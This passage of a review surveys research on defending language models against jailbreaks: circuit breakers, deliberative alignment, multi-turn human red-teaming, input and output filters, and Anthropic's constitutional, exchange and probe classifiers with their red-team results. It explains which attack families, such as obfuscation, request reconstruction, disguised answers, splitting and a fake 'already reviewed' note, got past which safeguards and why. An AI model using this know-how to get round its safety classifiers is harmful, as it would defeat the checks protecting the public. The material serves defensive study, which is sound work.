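Circuit breakers soon did much worse against stronger attacks. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, reached a 100% success rate by changing the model's numerical inputs directly, which an ordinary chatbot user can't do. Nasr and colleagues later reached 100% on HarmBench with text alone, using a language model they had trained by trial and error to attack this defence.

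The researchers gave their attacker large computing resources to test whether a defence could fail, not how much effort that would take. But the effort required also affects which techniques survive, because a defence that only a specially trained attacker can beat may still make casual users give up on copied prompts.

### Reasoning about written policy

Earlier safety training gave models examples of good and bad replies and left them to infer the rules. With deliberative alignment, OpenAI teaches the rules directly. According to OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), the company starts with a reasoning model (one that writes out intermediate steps before it answers) that has had no safety training. It gives this model the relevant safety policy along with each prompt and collects the reasoning and answers. It then removes the policy text and trains the model on the prompts, reasoning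 and answers, so that the model learns to recall the policy without being given it. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, a second model, which is given the policy, scores the answers.

This approach works particularly well against encoded requests. In OpenAI's example, the model decodes a disguised request in its reasoning, recognises both the forbidden content and the attempt to hide it, and refuses. Decoding reduces mismatched generalisation, because the model can then apply the same policy as it would to a plain-language request. The method should help less against innocent reframing or gradual escalation, because each message may comply with the policy on its own.

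OpenAI reported that o1 refused more of the known jailbreaks in StrongREJECT than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and fewer of the harmless but dangerous-looking requests in XSTest. These models differ in much more than deliberative alignment, so the comparison can't isolate its effect, and Nasr and colleagues consider fixed sets of known jailbreaks too easy a test. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) used a stronger reasoning model to teach a weaker one, and attributed unsafe behaviour in the trained model to the weaker model as it was before this training. If that is right, the weaker model learned new reasoning but kept some of its old behaviour.

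### Repeated tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Most of these experiments tested open models in a laboratory. In JailbreakRadar, Chu and colleagues also ran their attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks, except those that need access to a model's internals. After OpenAI switched the default GPT-3.5 from a June 2023 version to a January 2024 one on 16 February 2024, every attack except PAIR became less effective. Human-written prompts and most forms of obfuscation became much less effective. The effectiveness of PAIR, TAP and GPTFuzz, which can all try new versions of a prompt until one works, changed comparatively little. GPTFuzz creates these versions by making random changes to handwritten prompts.

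OpenAI did not say what it had changed. The default had also skipped the November 2023 version, on which most shared prompts already failed, so some of the drop in February may have come from work OpenAI had finished months before.

On GPT-4, only Base64 and one of the "developer mode" prompts became less effective, and only slightly. The name GPT-4 referred to the same June 2023 version throughout, so these stable results don't show that newer training failed. They serve as a rough control, because the same attacks worked almost as well over the same weeks when the model didn't change. The new version of GPT-3.5 therefore probably caused the drop on that model.

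### When a jailbreak became a handicap

Chu and colleagues also used nine attack methods to generate jailbreak prompts on Vicuna, an open model with weak safeguards, and then tried those prompts on seven other models. On GPT-3.5 the copied prompts worked 55% of the time on average, against 44% for questions asked directly. On Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 the copied prompts did worse than direct questions, averaging 28%, while direct questions worked 31% of the time on Llama 2 and 39% on the other two. The researchers suggest that the Llama models had learned to recognise unusual features of jailbreak prompts as well as harmful questions.

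Handwritten prompts show the same pattern more strongly. Three of the most popular prompts on JailbreakChat succeeded at most 2% of the time on Llama 3 and never on Llama 3.1. Their recognisable format had apparently come to trigger refusals, as on the November version of GPT-3.5.

Some of the failures may have other causes. An attempt counted as a success only if the reply contained the requested information, so a copied prompt that merely confused the model counted as a failure. The difference on Llama 2 is also small. Much of the success of plain questions came from milder topics such as political campaigning, where a jailbreak could improve the success rate only slightly.

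The adaptive methods succeeded much less often when their prompts were reused from another model. PAIR succeeded 46% of the time on Llama 3 when it could revise its prompts in response to that model, but 27% when it reused prompts developed on Vicuna. The corresponding rates for the template-based LAA were 88% and 36%. The procedure for finding prompts therefore survived safety training better than the prompts themselves. Training on the prompts from one run may block them, but the next run can produce others.

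### Conversations over several messages

People can also adapt their attacks over the course of a conversation. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) tested four versions of Llama 3 8B, each with a different trained defence, against experienced red-teamers. For each of 240 HarmBench requests, a red-teamer had 30 minutes to jailbreak the model. If the attempt succeeded only partly or a reviewer rejected it, other red-teamers could start again from scratch. A jailbreak counted only if human reviewers and GPT-4o both judged the answer harmful.

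For three of the defences, the researchers also ran six automated single-message attacks, and counted a request as jailbroken if any of the six succeeded. DeRTa trains a model to stop partway through a harmful answer and refuse. Cygnet combines circuit breakers with other controls on activations, and its result for the automated attacks comes from its developers.

| Defence | Automated attacks, one message | Human attacks, several messages allowed |
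|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 8% | 52% |
| Latent adversarial training | 10% | 75% |
| DeRTa | 68% | 88% |
| Cygnet | 0% | 70% |

About 92% of the successful human attacks needed more than one message. Results from automated attacks were also a poor predictor of results from human ones. Cygnet resisted automated attacks better than basic circuit breakers did, but people broke it more often.

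Gradual escalation and obfuscation worked against all four defences. Several red-teamers found fictional framing less useful than against ordinary models and relied more on replacing sensitive terms with harmless ones. Obfuscation thus survived as a family of techniques, although fixed encodings such as Base64 did poorly on Llama models in Chu and colleagues' tests.

Li and colleagues caution against reading the table as a direct measure of the effect of extra messages, because the human attackers were skilled, had time to experiment and cost far more than the automated attacks. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024), which compared prompts with identical content in single-message and multi-message form, comes closer to isolating that effect. Protection against either form did not guarantee protection against the other. Spreading a request over several messages was not always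 an advantage, but testing a defence on only one form could easily miss a weakness to the other.

A likely reason for the gap is that developers often conduct refusal training on short conversations with a single request. Since 2024, researchers have tried to close it by training on longer examples. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) describes training on whole harmful conversations, on pairs of better and worse replies, and in games where an attacking model and a defending model improve against each other. These methods make models more robust overall, but they can still miss danger that builds up in the early messages, or guard against it so broadly that the model becomes less helpful. Earlier jailbreak benchmarks also focused mainly on single messages, according to *MT-JailBench* (2026).

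### How far training holds now

By late 2025 some models had become much harder to jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Davies (2025), a member of the institute's red team, says in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the earlier model in such a comparison took about ten minutes with a publicly known attack, while the later one took more than seven hours. The institute had still found a way past every system it tested.

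Davies attributes the improvement mainly to deliberate investment in separate classifiers and additional training. In a competition that the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan, more capable models were only slightly more robust, and a standard measure of capability explained about 10% of the variation in robustness. This agrees with what Wei and colleagues predicted in 2023, that making models larger would not be enough to solve the problem.

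Automated attacks have also improved. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of the institute's experts trying in May to get forbidden information about a biological weapon from a chatbot, and turning to a custom algorithm when the chatbot refused.

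None of these results measures training by itself, because the best-defended systems also use classifiers. The closest is another comparison Davies made, within a single model. The institute took about five hours to jailbreak the model for biological misuse, where the developer had concentrated its protection, and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. If the classifiers covered only biological requests, the model's training alone held out against experts for roughly ten minutes.

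## What did filters on inputs and outputs stop?

Davies attributed much of the recent progress against jailbreaks to classifiers that work separately from the model. Freely available classifiers recognise familiar jailbreak texts well, but they often miss new prompts that an attacking program writes for each question. In January 2025 Anthropic published results for a more ambitious system, which used classifiers trained for one narrow subject to check both the model's inputs and its outputs.

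### Off-the-shelf filters

Chu and colleagues tested eight defences that a developer can add to a model without retraining it. Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, checks the prompt for signs of an attack. OpenAI's moderation classifier and three versions of Meta's Llama Guard check for harmful content. A perplexity filter blocks text to which a language model assigns a very low probability, such as a string of random characters. Erase-and-check deletes parts of the prompt and runs a safety filter on what remains. Self-Reminder, the only defence that isn't a filter, wraps the prompt in text that reminds the model to answer responsibly.

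The table shows average success rates for some of the attacks. MasterKey uses a language model to rewrite handwritten jailbreaks, and COLD is a gradient search designed for stealth.

| Attack | Starts from a known template? | No added defence | Prompt Guard | All eight defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A "developer mode" prompt | Yes | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| MasterKey | Yes | 52% | 0% | 0% |
| GPTFuzz | Yes | 55% | 1% | 0% |
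| COLD | No | 45% | 39% | 17% |
| PAIR | No | 61% | 53% | 17% |
| TAP | No | 64% | 59% | 19% |
| DrAttack | No | 62% | 55% | 34% |

Prompt Guard alone stopped nearly every attack built on a known template, including automated ones that changed the template many times. These automated attacks start from a popular jailbreak and usually keep many of the features that a classifier has learned from earlier attacks. PAIR and TAP write a new prompt for each question, while DrAttack breaks the question up and replaces its sensitive words. Prompts from these three methods therefore have less in common and read more like ordinary text.

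But the filters also stopped some attacks that use no template. The success rate of GCG, for example, fell from 57% to 2% under all eight defences, probably because a perplexity filter can easily detect its unreadable strings. The same filter reduced the success rate of requests in Zulu from 28% to 4%, because it was based on GPT-2, an old model that assigns Zulu text a low probability.

These differences would push attackers strongly towards COLD, PAIR, TAP and DrAttack. If attackers started by using the 16 tested methods equally often, the selection formula predicts that these four would make up about 30% of attacks in the next round without the added defences and about 85% with them.

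The test probably makes the filters look stronger than they would be against a determined attacker. Chu and colleagues kept the attack settings from their main experiment, in which the programs adapted prompts to the model but not to any filter. An attacker who knew about Prompt Guard could keep rewriting a prompt until it got past both the filter and the model. But the surviving 17 to 34% may overstate how much dangerous material got through. The models answered 41% of the questions without any jailbreak, mostly on milder topics, and a filter designed to catch serious harm would be unlikely to block those.

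### Filters before and after the model

A filter can also check what the model writes. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) compared defences at different points and then combined them. They began with 19 attacks but dropped the persona prompts early, because DAN, AIM and a "developer mode" prompt almost never worked on GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. Plain requests succeeded slightly more often on both models.

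They kept five attacks. "Adaptive", which Chu and colleagues call LAA, combines a template with a suffix found by random search. DSN adds suffixes found by gradient search. Refusal suppression tells the model not to use the usual wording of a refusal. SequentialBreak places the forbidden request in a series of other tasks, and ReNeLLM uses a language model to rewrite the request and nest it inside another task.

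WildGuard, one of the classifiers, can judge either the prompt alone or the prompt together with the answer. When it judges both, it is an exchange classifier, although Luo and Han call it an output guard. The table gives results for GPT-3.5. The last row shows the combination Luo and Han recommend where security matters most: two prompt filters, Self-Reminder and three exchange classifiers.

| Defence | Adaptive | DSN | Refusal suppression | SequentialBreak | ReNeLLM |
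|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 94% | 92% | 100% | 95% |
| WildGuard on the prompt | 0% | 3% | 2% | 26% | 72% |
| WildGuard on prompt and answer | 12% | 20% | 6% | 60% | 35% |
| Recommended combination | 0% | 1% | 0% | 6% | 7% |

A request counts as jailbroken if any attempt succeeded, and the attacks had between 5 and 80 attempts each, so results can be compared within a column but not across columns. WildGuard missed ReNeLLM more often when it judged only the prompt than when it also judged the answer, and the reverse was true for SequentialBreak. This is probably because ReNeLLM disguises the request but still produces a recognisable answer, whereas SequentialBreak leaves the request fairly readable and hides the answer among other material.

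Combining the filters worked well because they had different weaknesses. The recommended combination reduced attack success by 97%, averaged over Vicuna and GPT-3.5, but it added about two seconds to each response and needed extra models with 43 billion parameters in total. Two other combinations reduced attack success by about 98% but lowered the quality of ordinary answers more. Self-Reminder alone reduced attack success by only 18% on average.

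Luo and Han repeated the test on two newer models with reasoning turned off. The recommended combination stopped every attack on GPT-5.4-mini. On Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite it stopped everything except SequentialBreak, whose success rate fell from 99.5% to 16.5%. The combination also blocked about 8% of 250 harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Without the combination, neither model had refused any of these.

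All the attacks used a single message, so the experiment didn't test whether the filters would stop gradual escalation. Luo and Han also chose the attacks because they had worked on undefended models, which could leave out techniques designed to get past a filter.

### How Anthropic trained its classifiers

Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers for one domain at a time, whereas general-purpose filters have to recognise many kinds of harm. They started from a "constitution", a list of written rules about what to block and what to allow. Their published example, on chemical weapons, forbids help with acquiring, producing or using certain chemicals and permits topics such as school chemistry, cooking and common medicines. It also permits harmful subjects outside chemistry, such as counterfeiting, because this system is meant to block only chemical weapons.

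A language model trained to be helpful but not to refuse then writes questions for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any accidental refusals. Anthropic gets a large set of labelled examples without having to collect real attacks, and can cover a new danger by changing the rules and generating new data.

The researchers then vary the examples so that the classifiers also learn to recognise disguised requests. They translate and paraphrase them, change the system prompt, and apply known jailbreak techniques alone and in combination. For an early prototype, they also had a model generate new attacks from descriptions of existing ones, including attacks that ran over several messages. They left these generated attacks out of the later chemical-weapons system because the supposedly harmless examples from the same process were too close to the forbidden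 topics.

The input classifier is a language model that reads the whole prompt and labels it harmful or harmless by predicting the next words. It learns to block forbidden requests, as well as prompts that try to agree on a code with the model or get it to disguise its answer so that nobody could understand it without the prompt. This protects the output classifier, which reads only the answer.

After every token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If this estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. Users can therefore read an answer as the model writes it, instead of waiting for a check at the end.

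For an answer of *T* tokens, *t₁* to *t_T*, training minimises

*L* = λ · *L*_NTP(*t₁*, …, *t_T*) + the sum over *k* = 1, …, *T* of *L*_BCE(*y*, *pₖ*)

Here *y* is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and *pₖ* is the classifier's estimate of *y* after *k* tokens. *L*_BCE, the binary cross-entropy, equals −log *pₖ* for a harmful answer and −log(1 − *pₖ*) for a harmless one, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss. The sum includes every token, but *y* always describes the complete answer, so the classifier learns to raise its estimate as soon as the opening suggests that the answer will be harmful. *L*_NTP is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, which acts as a stabiliser with weight λ.

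The estimate *pₖ* changes during training. If *sₖ* is the score at token *k* alone, then

*pₖ* = (1 − ω) · *sₖ* + ω · max(*s₁*, …, *sₖ*)

and ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. The reason for moving to the highest score so far is that the system can't take back a decision to stop. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and the first three scores are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The answer ends after the second token, and the low third score makes no difference. Using the maximum from the start would match this behaviour better, but it made training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token then affects how the classifier changes.

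Stopping an answer midway helps only if it happens before harmful information appears. Sharma and colleagues checked this with 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts. The system blocked 96.7% of the attempts, but in about 1.2% of all attempts it stopped the answer only after harmful information had appeared.

### What each layer stopped

None of the red-teamers who tried to break the prototype, which protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues later ran a random tenth of the red-teamers' prompts on setups with different defences. An attempt counted as a success if the answer scored at least half as high for harmful detail as a typical answer from a model without safety training.

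| Setup | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No safety training | 16% |
| Safety training | 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Even on a model with no safety training, 84% of the prompts failed. According to the study, this is probably because the red-teamers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers. The model may then have answered the altered question without refusing, but left out the information the original question asked for. These failures therefore don't show that the model was safe, and the 0.5% is not an estimate of how often a new attack would succeed.

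Comparing the rows is more useful. Safety training removed only about an eighth of the successful jailbreaks. The input classifier removed six-sevenths of those that remained, and the output classifier removed three-quarters of the rest. This doesn't show that the input classifier is stronger, because the output classifier was tested only on jailbreaks that the input classifier had missed. The prompts came from people trying to beat classifiers, which may be why safety training made so little difference.

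A separate test used the chemical-weapons system, whose classifiers were based on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers generated jailbreaks for ten questions by combining published techniques, ideas from their own red-teaming, ciphers, translations and paraphrases. They set aside for testing 5,681 attempts that used techniques absent from the classifiers' training, including some designed to evade classifiers. The success rate of these attempts fell from 86% with safety training alone to less than 5% with the classifiers. No single technique obtained answers to all ten questions.

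The starting rate was much higher here because the researchers had first discarded every prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a model without safety training. The bar for success was also lower, since an answer needed to cover only a quarter of the topics in an unrestricted answer, including at least two harmful ones. This is good evidence that the classifiers generalised to new combinations of tricks, but nobody adjusted those attacks in response to the system's refusals.

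### What the classifiers cost

The prototype was far too strict for ordinary use, since it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. For the chemical-weapons system, the researchers wrote more rules about harmless content, enlarged the training data and reset the thresholds. On a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, this system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. Prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as the classifier, without special training, would have cost more and blocked more harmless conversations.

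The rules about harmless content also made the system better at stopping attacks. Without the examples generated from them, the share of jailbreaks it caught dropped by more than 40%. The researchers set the thresholds to keep false positives below a fixed limit. A classifier that confuses ordinary chemistry with weapons chemistry needs a higher threshold to stay within that limit, so it misses more attacks.

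The increase in refusals was larger for chemists than the average. Among 1,000 harmless conversations about chemistry, the classifiers blocked 3.4% in addition to the 3.6% that the model itself refused. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26% of the much harder questions in GPQA. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes at the same level of protection, so some of the mistakes came from the small classifier's limited ability in chemistry.

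### Which families should an output classifier remove?

An output classifier that reads only the answer can check it regardless of how the prompt got the model to write it. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) demonstrates this advantage with a deliberately simple rule that a model must never write the word "purple". Models trained with one standard method followed the rule on every ordinary test prompt, but suffixes found by GCG search made them break it at least 96% of the time. Further training on those suffixes protected the models completely against similar ones, but the protection failed when the researchers ran the search again on the newly trained models. A program that checks the answer for "purple" doesn't have this weakness, because no prompt can change how it works.

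The same holds when the forbidden content is a short list of secrets. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), a filter that compared answers with such a list let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence eventually failed. Dangerous knowledge is harder to define, because nobody can list every sentence that would help someone make a weapon. A classifier therefore has to classify text by its meaning, and it can make mistakes.

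A good output classifier should still stop any family of jailbreaks that changes only the prompt, provided the answer comes back in plain language. These families include personas, instruction overrides, unreadable suffixes, encoded questions and the prompts from PAIR and TAP, however varied. The results from Sharma and colleagues support this, since their output classifier did better on the held-back techniques than on the familiar ones. An unfamiliar technique gives the input classifier a new kind of prompt, but the model's answer may look much like any other. The researchers suggest another reason: some of the held-back techniques made the model's answers worse and therefore more suspicious.

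Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) proved in *LLM Censorship* that a filter on answers alone can't reliably stop disguised answers. If the filter allows some texts and forbids others, there is a code *g* that turns some forbidden text *x* into a permitted text *g*(*x*). If the model can apply the code and the user can reverse it, the model can answer with *g*(*x*) and the user can recover *x*. A filter that doesn't know which codes the user knows can prevent this only by blocking everything.

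The proof describes the worst case and assumes a model that can apply any code correctly. In practice a classifier can treat unreadable text as suspicious, and Anthropic's input classifier blocks attempts to teach the model a cipher, regardless of the message. That also blocks people who use ciphers for fun. This defence should work less well against a code made of ordinary words, where the answer reads like harmless prose to anyone who hasn't seen the question. Attackers later got past Anthropic's classifiers with disguised answers of this general kind.

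Splitting should also survive. Glukhov and colleagues describe a user who asks for harmless components in separate conversations and then assembles them. Each answer is acceptable on its own, so even a filter that judged every answer correctly would let them all through. But the user must know how the parts fit together, so the method is less useful to non-experts, who were Anthropic's main concern. Glukhov and colleagues recommend access controls and monitoring of users, because the evidence of misuse is spread over many conversations.

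Gradual escalation should fail if it ends in one plainly forbidden answer, since the number of earlier messages doesn't affect the output classifier. It should survive if the attacker spreads the information thinly over many answers, which works much like splitting.

Innocent reframing depends most on which answers the provider chooses to block. Claiming to be a researcher shouldn't help if the answer contains something the rules clearly forbid. But if a chemist and an attacker would want the same explanation, the classifier can't tell them apart from the answer. A lower threshold would block more of these attacks, but it would also block more advanced chemistry questions, which the system already blocked about a quarter of the time.

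## What changed when classifiers read question and answer together?

Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers worked as a pair, one reading only the prompt and the other only the answer. Attacks could therefore get through when neither the prompt nor the answer looked harmful without the other. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., Anthropic, January 2026) describes two classes of attack that exploited this gap, and a new system that reads the prompt and answer together.

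### Two ways round separate classifiers

A reconstruction attack, part of the splitting family, spreads a forbidden request across harmless-looking pieces, usually inside a longer text, and has the model put them together. The input classifier reads the prompt before the model has done this, so it must assemble the pieces itself to recognise the request, which is harder than recognising one written out in full. Anthropic had also built the input classifier from Claude Haiku 3.5, a smaller model than the Claude Sonnet 3.7 it protected, so Sonnet could probably piece together some requests that the classifier couldn't.

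An output obfuscation attack gets the model to disguise its answer, for example by using metaphor or replacing sensitive names with innocent ones. If the prompt explains the disguise, the same answer can be harmless after one prompt and dangerous after another. A classifier that sees only the answer must give it the same score both times, so it can't block the dangerous conversation without also blocking the harmless one. Some disguises don't depend on the prompt. An output classifier can decode Base64, for example, without seeing the prompt.

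Attackers could combine the two techniques, using reconstruction to get the request past the input classifier and obfuscation to get the answer past the output classifier. Both techniques tend to make the model's answers worse, though by widely varying amounts.

Anthropic had partly foreseen this, since Sharma and colleagues had trained the first input classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication. But an input classifier runs before the model uses a code, so it can separate dangerous codes from harmless ones only by predicting what the model will write. A reconstruction attack may not resemble a code until the model starts to answer.

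*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) shows how judging obfuscated prompts by their form can cause errors. It studies prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in text that a model reads. The researchers added 24 malicious examples, some encoded and some split into pieces, to the training data of a small input classifier. Its detection of malicious obfuscated prompts rose from 23.3% to 96.0%, but the share of harmless obfuscated prompts it classified correctly fell from 92.0% to 9.3%. The training data had no harmless prompts in these forms. Anthropic's training data did, so its classifiers should have made this mistake much less often.

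American and British government institutes had been finding similar weaknesses. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists jailbreaks they found in successive versions of the classifiers. Several used ciphers or broke harmful text into innocent-looking fragments. One universal jailbreak encoded whole exchanges so that the classifiers missed them, and Anthropic responded by restructuring its safeguards instead of just patching that jailbreak. The exchange classifier was probably part of this restructuring.

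### How the exchange classifier works

The exchange classifier first scores the prompt alone, as the input classifier did. While the model writes its answer, the classifier scores each new batch of tokens together with the whole conversation up to that point. It keeps its earlier computations in memory, so it doesn't reprocess the prompt for every batch.

If the model starts to assemble scattered pieces, the classifier can read the result. Cunningham and colleagues found that the assembled text often resembled ciphers that input classifiers had already learned to block. If the model answers in disguised terms, the classifier also has the prompt that explains them. Anthropic used its standard input classifier, with no special training for this task, and let it keep reading past the end of the prompt.

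Reading the question and answer together doesn't always help. In Luo and Han's experiments, the WildGuard classifier missed one attack more often when it judged the prompt and answer together than when it judged the prompt alone. Anthropic's design reduces this risk by scoring the prompt alone first. Instructions in the prompt can also target any classifier that reads it. The government testers found that a false note saying a human had already reviewed the material could get past early versions of the classifiers. Anthropic says it has patched this weakness.

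The exchange classifier took about 50% more compute to run than the separate classifiers, because a Haiku-sized model now read the answers as well as the prompts, whereas the old output classifier had been smaller.

### A cheaper first stage

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues built a two-stage cascade. A classifier about a third of the size of the main one reads every exchange and passes on the suspicious ones, and the main classifier decides whether to block them. A false alarm at the first stage only uses some extra computation, so they could make that stage sensitive enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier red-teaming. About 10% of traffic reached the second stage.

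This cascade blocks an exchange only if both stages flag it. That keeps false positives down, but an attacker needs to fool only one stage. Adding a weaker classifier in front can therefore save money, but it can't make the main classifier catch more attacks.

The cascade cost less than a fifth as much to run as the single exchange classifier. A newer, more efficient main classifier cut the cost to a third by itself, which saved more than adding the first stage did.

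### The linear probe

The first stage accounted for about 77% of the cascade's cost because it read everything. In the final system, a linear probe takes its place. This is a very simple classifier that works on the activations of the guarded model, which the model computes anyway as it writes. At token *t*, the probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

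*zₜ* = *W*ᵀ*ψₜ* + *b*

*pₜ* = σ(*zₜ*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*zₜ*))

Here *ψₜ* is the list of activations from all the model's layers at that token, *W* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. A score *zₜ* of 0 means a probability of 50%.

A single token can produce a high score by accident, and one flag is enough to interrupt the user. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the scores over 16 tokens:

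*z̄ₜ* = (*zₜ* + *zₜ₋₁* + … + *zₜ₋₁₅*) / 16

Suppose 15 tokens score −4 and one scores 10. The high score alone would mean a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average of all 16 is −3.1, which means about 4%. Harmful text usually produces high scores over many tokens, so averaging affects it much less. In use, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, so it needs to store only one number.

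The training labels cause another difficulty, because each label describes a whole exchange. Imagine two answers with the same harmless opening, only one of which goes on to give dangerous information. An ordinary loss would push the probe towards 50% throughout the opening, although nothing harmful has appeared yet. Cunningham and colleagues instead minimised

*L* = the sum over *t* of *wₜ* · *L*_BCE(*y*, σ(*z̄ₜ*))

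where *y* is the label and *L*_BCE the binary cross-entropy, as in the first system. The weight *wₜ* is proportional to exp(*z̄ₜ*/τ), the weights add up to 1, and the researchers set τ to 1. Tokens that the probe scores as harmless get little weight, so it can treat the shared opening as harmless almost without penalty. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange gets a large weight and a large penalty. Removing either the averaging or the weighting roughly tripled the attack success rate, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026*.

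A probe takes very little compute to run. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that one for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues reported in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that an earlier version performed as well as a classifier 2% of the guarded model's size.

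The researchers tested the new probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had kept out of the training data. With every classifier set to the same refusal rate on ordinary conversations, the probe did almost as well as the main classifier, and a combination of the two did better than either. The mistakes of the probe and the main classifier tended to overlap less than those of the two separate classifiers in the earlier cascade. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

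The probe may be especially useful against obfuscation. The model has to work out what a disguised request means before it can answer, so the meaning may show up in its activations even if a smaller classifier misses it in the text. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* adds that a model's internal representations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its output. Circuit breakers give reason for caution, because they also act on activations and Nasr and colleagues still defeated them with text alone. Results on a fixed set of old exchanges can't show how well the probe resists attackers who adapt to it.

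Anthropic used the probe to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system then decided on a weighted score:

*z*_final = 0.55 · *z*_probe + 0.45 · *z*_classifier

A strong signal from the probe can lead to a block even if the second classifier's result is uncertain, which was impossible in the earlier cascade.

### Were the new systems harder to break?

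Anthropic paid red-teamers to try to get all four systems to answer eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a serious vulnerability when a single attack got answers to at least six of the eight, each with at least half the detail score of an unprotected model's answer. The table gives exact 95% Poisson intervals for the counts, assuming that vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a constant rate.

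| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | 95% interval | Relative computing cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

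The final system's rate is about a quarter of the separate classifiers' rate, but the intervals overlap widely. A direct comparison is also inconclusive, because if the two systems had been equally hard to break, the final one would still have had at most one of their 14 vulnerabilities about 15% of the time.

The evidence is somewhat better for reading question and answer together in general. The three systems that did so had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries in total. If they had been no harder to break than the separate classifiers, a result at least this favourable would have occurred about 4% of the time. That figure probably overstates the evidence, because a red-teamer who finds one weakness may well submit several attacks based on it.

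The number of queries is also a poor measure of effort. Red-teamers sent the final system 198,000 queries in an estimated 1,736 hours, or about 114 an hour, which suggests that some of them used scripts. If more people use scripts, vulnerabilities found per query can fall even if the defence hasn't improved.

Discovery times, which the red-teamers mostly reported themselves, don't show a clear trend either. Four attacks on the separate classifiers got answers to all eight questions, after 27 hours on average. One attack on the exchange classifier did so, after 100 hours. Nobody in the programme got all eight answers from the later systems. The five vulnerabilities in the cascade took 33 hours on average to find. The only one in the final system took 30 hours, longer than the quickest discovery against any other system.

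The four tests also differed in ways that could have affected the results:

- The separate classifiers protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two systems protected Claude Opus 4, and the final one protected Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to matter little, because in the earlier research the classifiers had contributed far more to robustness than the model.
- The exchange classifier had both more context and a larger model reading the answers than the system it replaced. Sharma and colleagues had found that larger classifiers are more robust, so context may not deserve all the credit.
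- For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced half the questions, showed red-teamers sample questions with marking criteria, and raised the top reward to $35,000. These changes probably made the red-teamers more effective. But Anthropic also paid less for attacks that answered fewer questions, so people had less reason to submit one that worked on only six.

Cunningham and colleagues say that no red-teamer in the programme found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that gets answers to all eight questions, for the cascade or the final system. Under the usual definition, which requires answers to only most of the questions, all 21 serious vulnerabilities in the table would count as universal. They add in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. The lack of one in the bounty reports was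 therefore poor evidence that none existed. This is even more relevant now, because Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its automated red-teaming matches or beats the best human bounty submissions.

The savings in computation are much clearer than the gain in security. The final system needed about a fortieth of the computation of the single exchange classifier, and Anthropic estimates that it would add roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

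How much the refusal rate fell depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports a drop of 87%, from 0.38% for the original chemical-weapons system to 0.05%. Compared with the separate classifiers in the table, the drop is about a third, and the final system refused slightly more traffic than the two before it. These rates include any refusals of real attempts at misuse, so they aren't exact false-positive rates. They also depend on how much a provider decides to block. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Anthropic began with a very broad biology classifier for the later Claude Fable 5 so that it could release the model sooner, and then worked on narrowing it.

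### What is left of obfuscation

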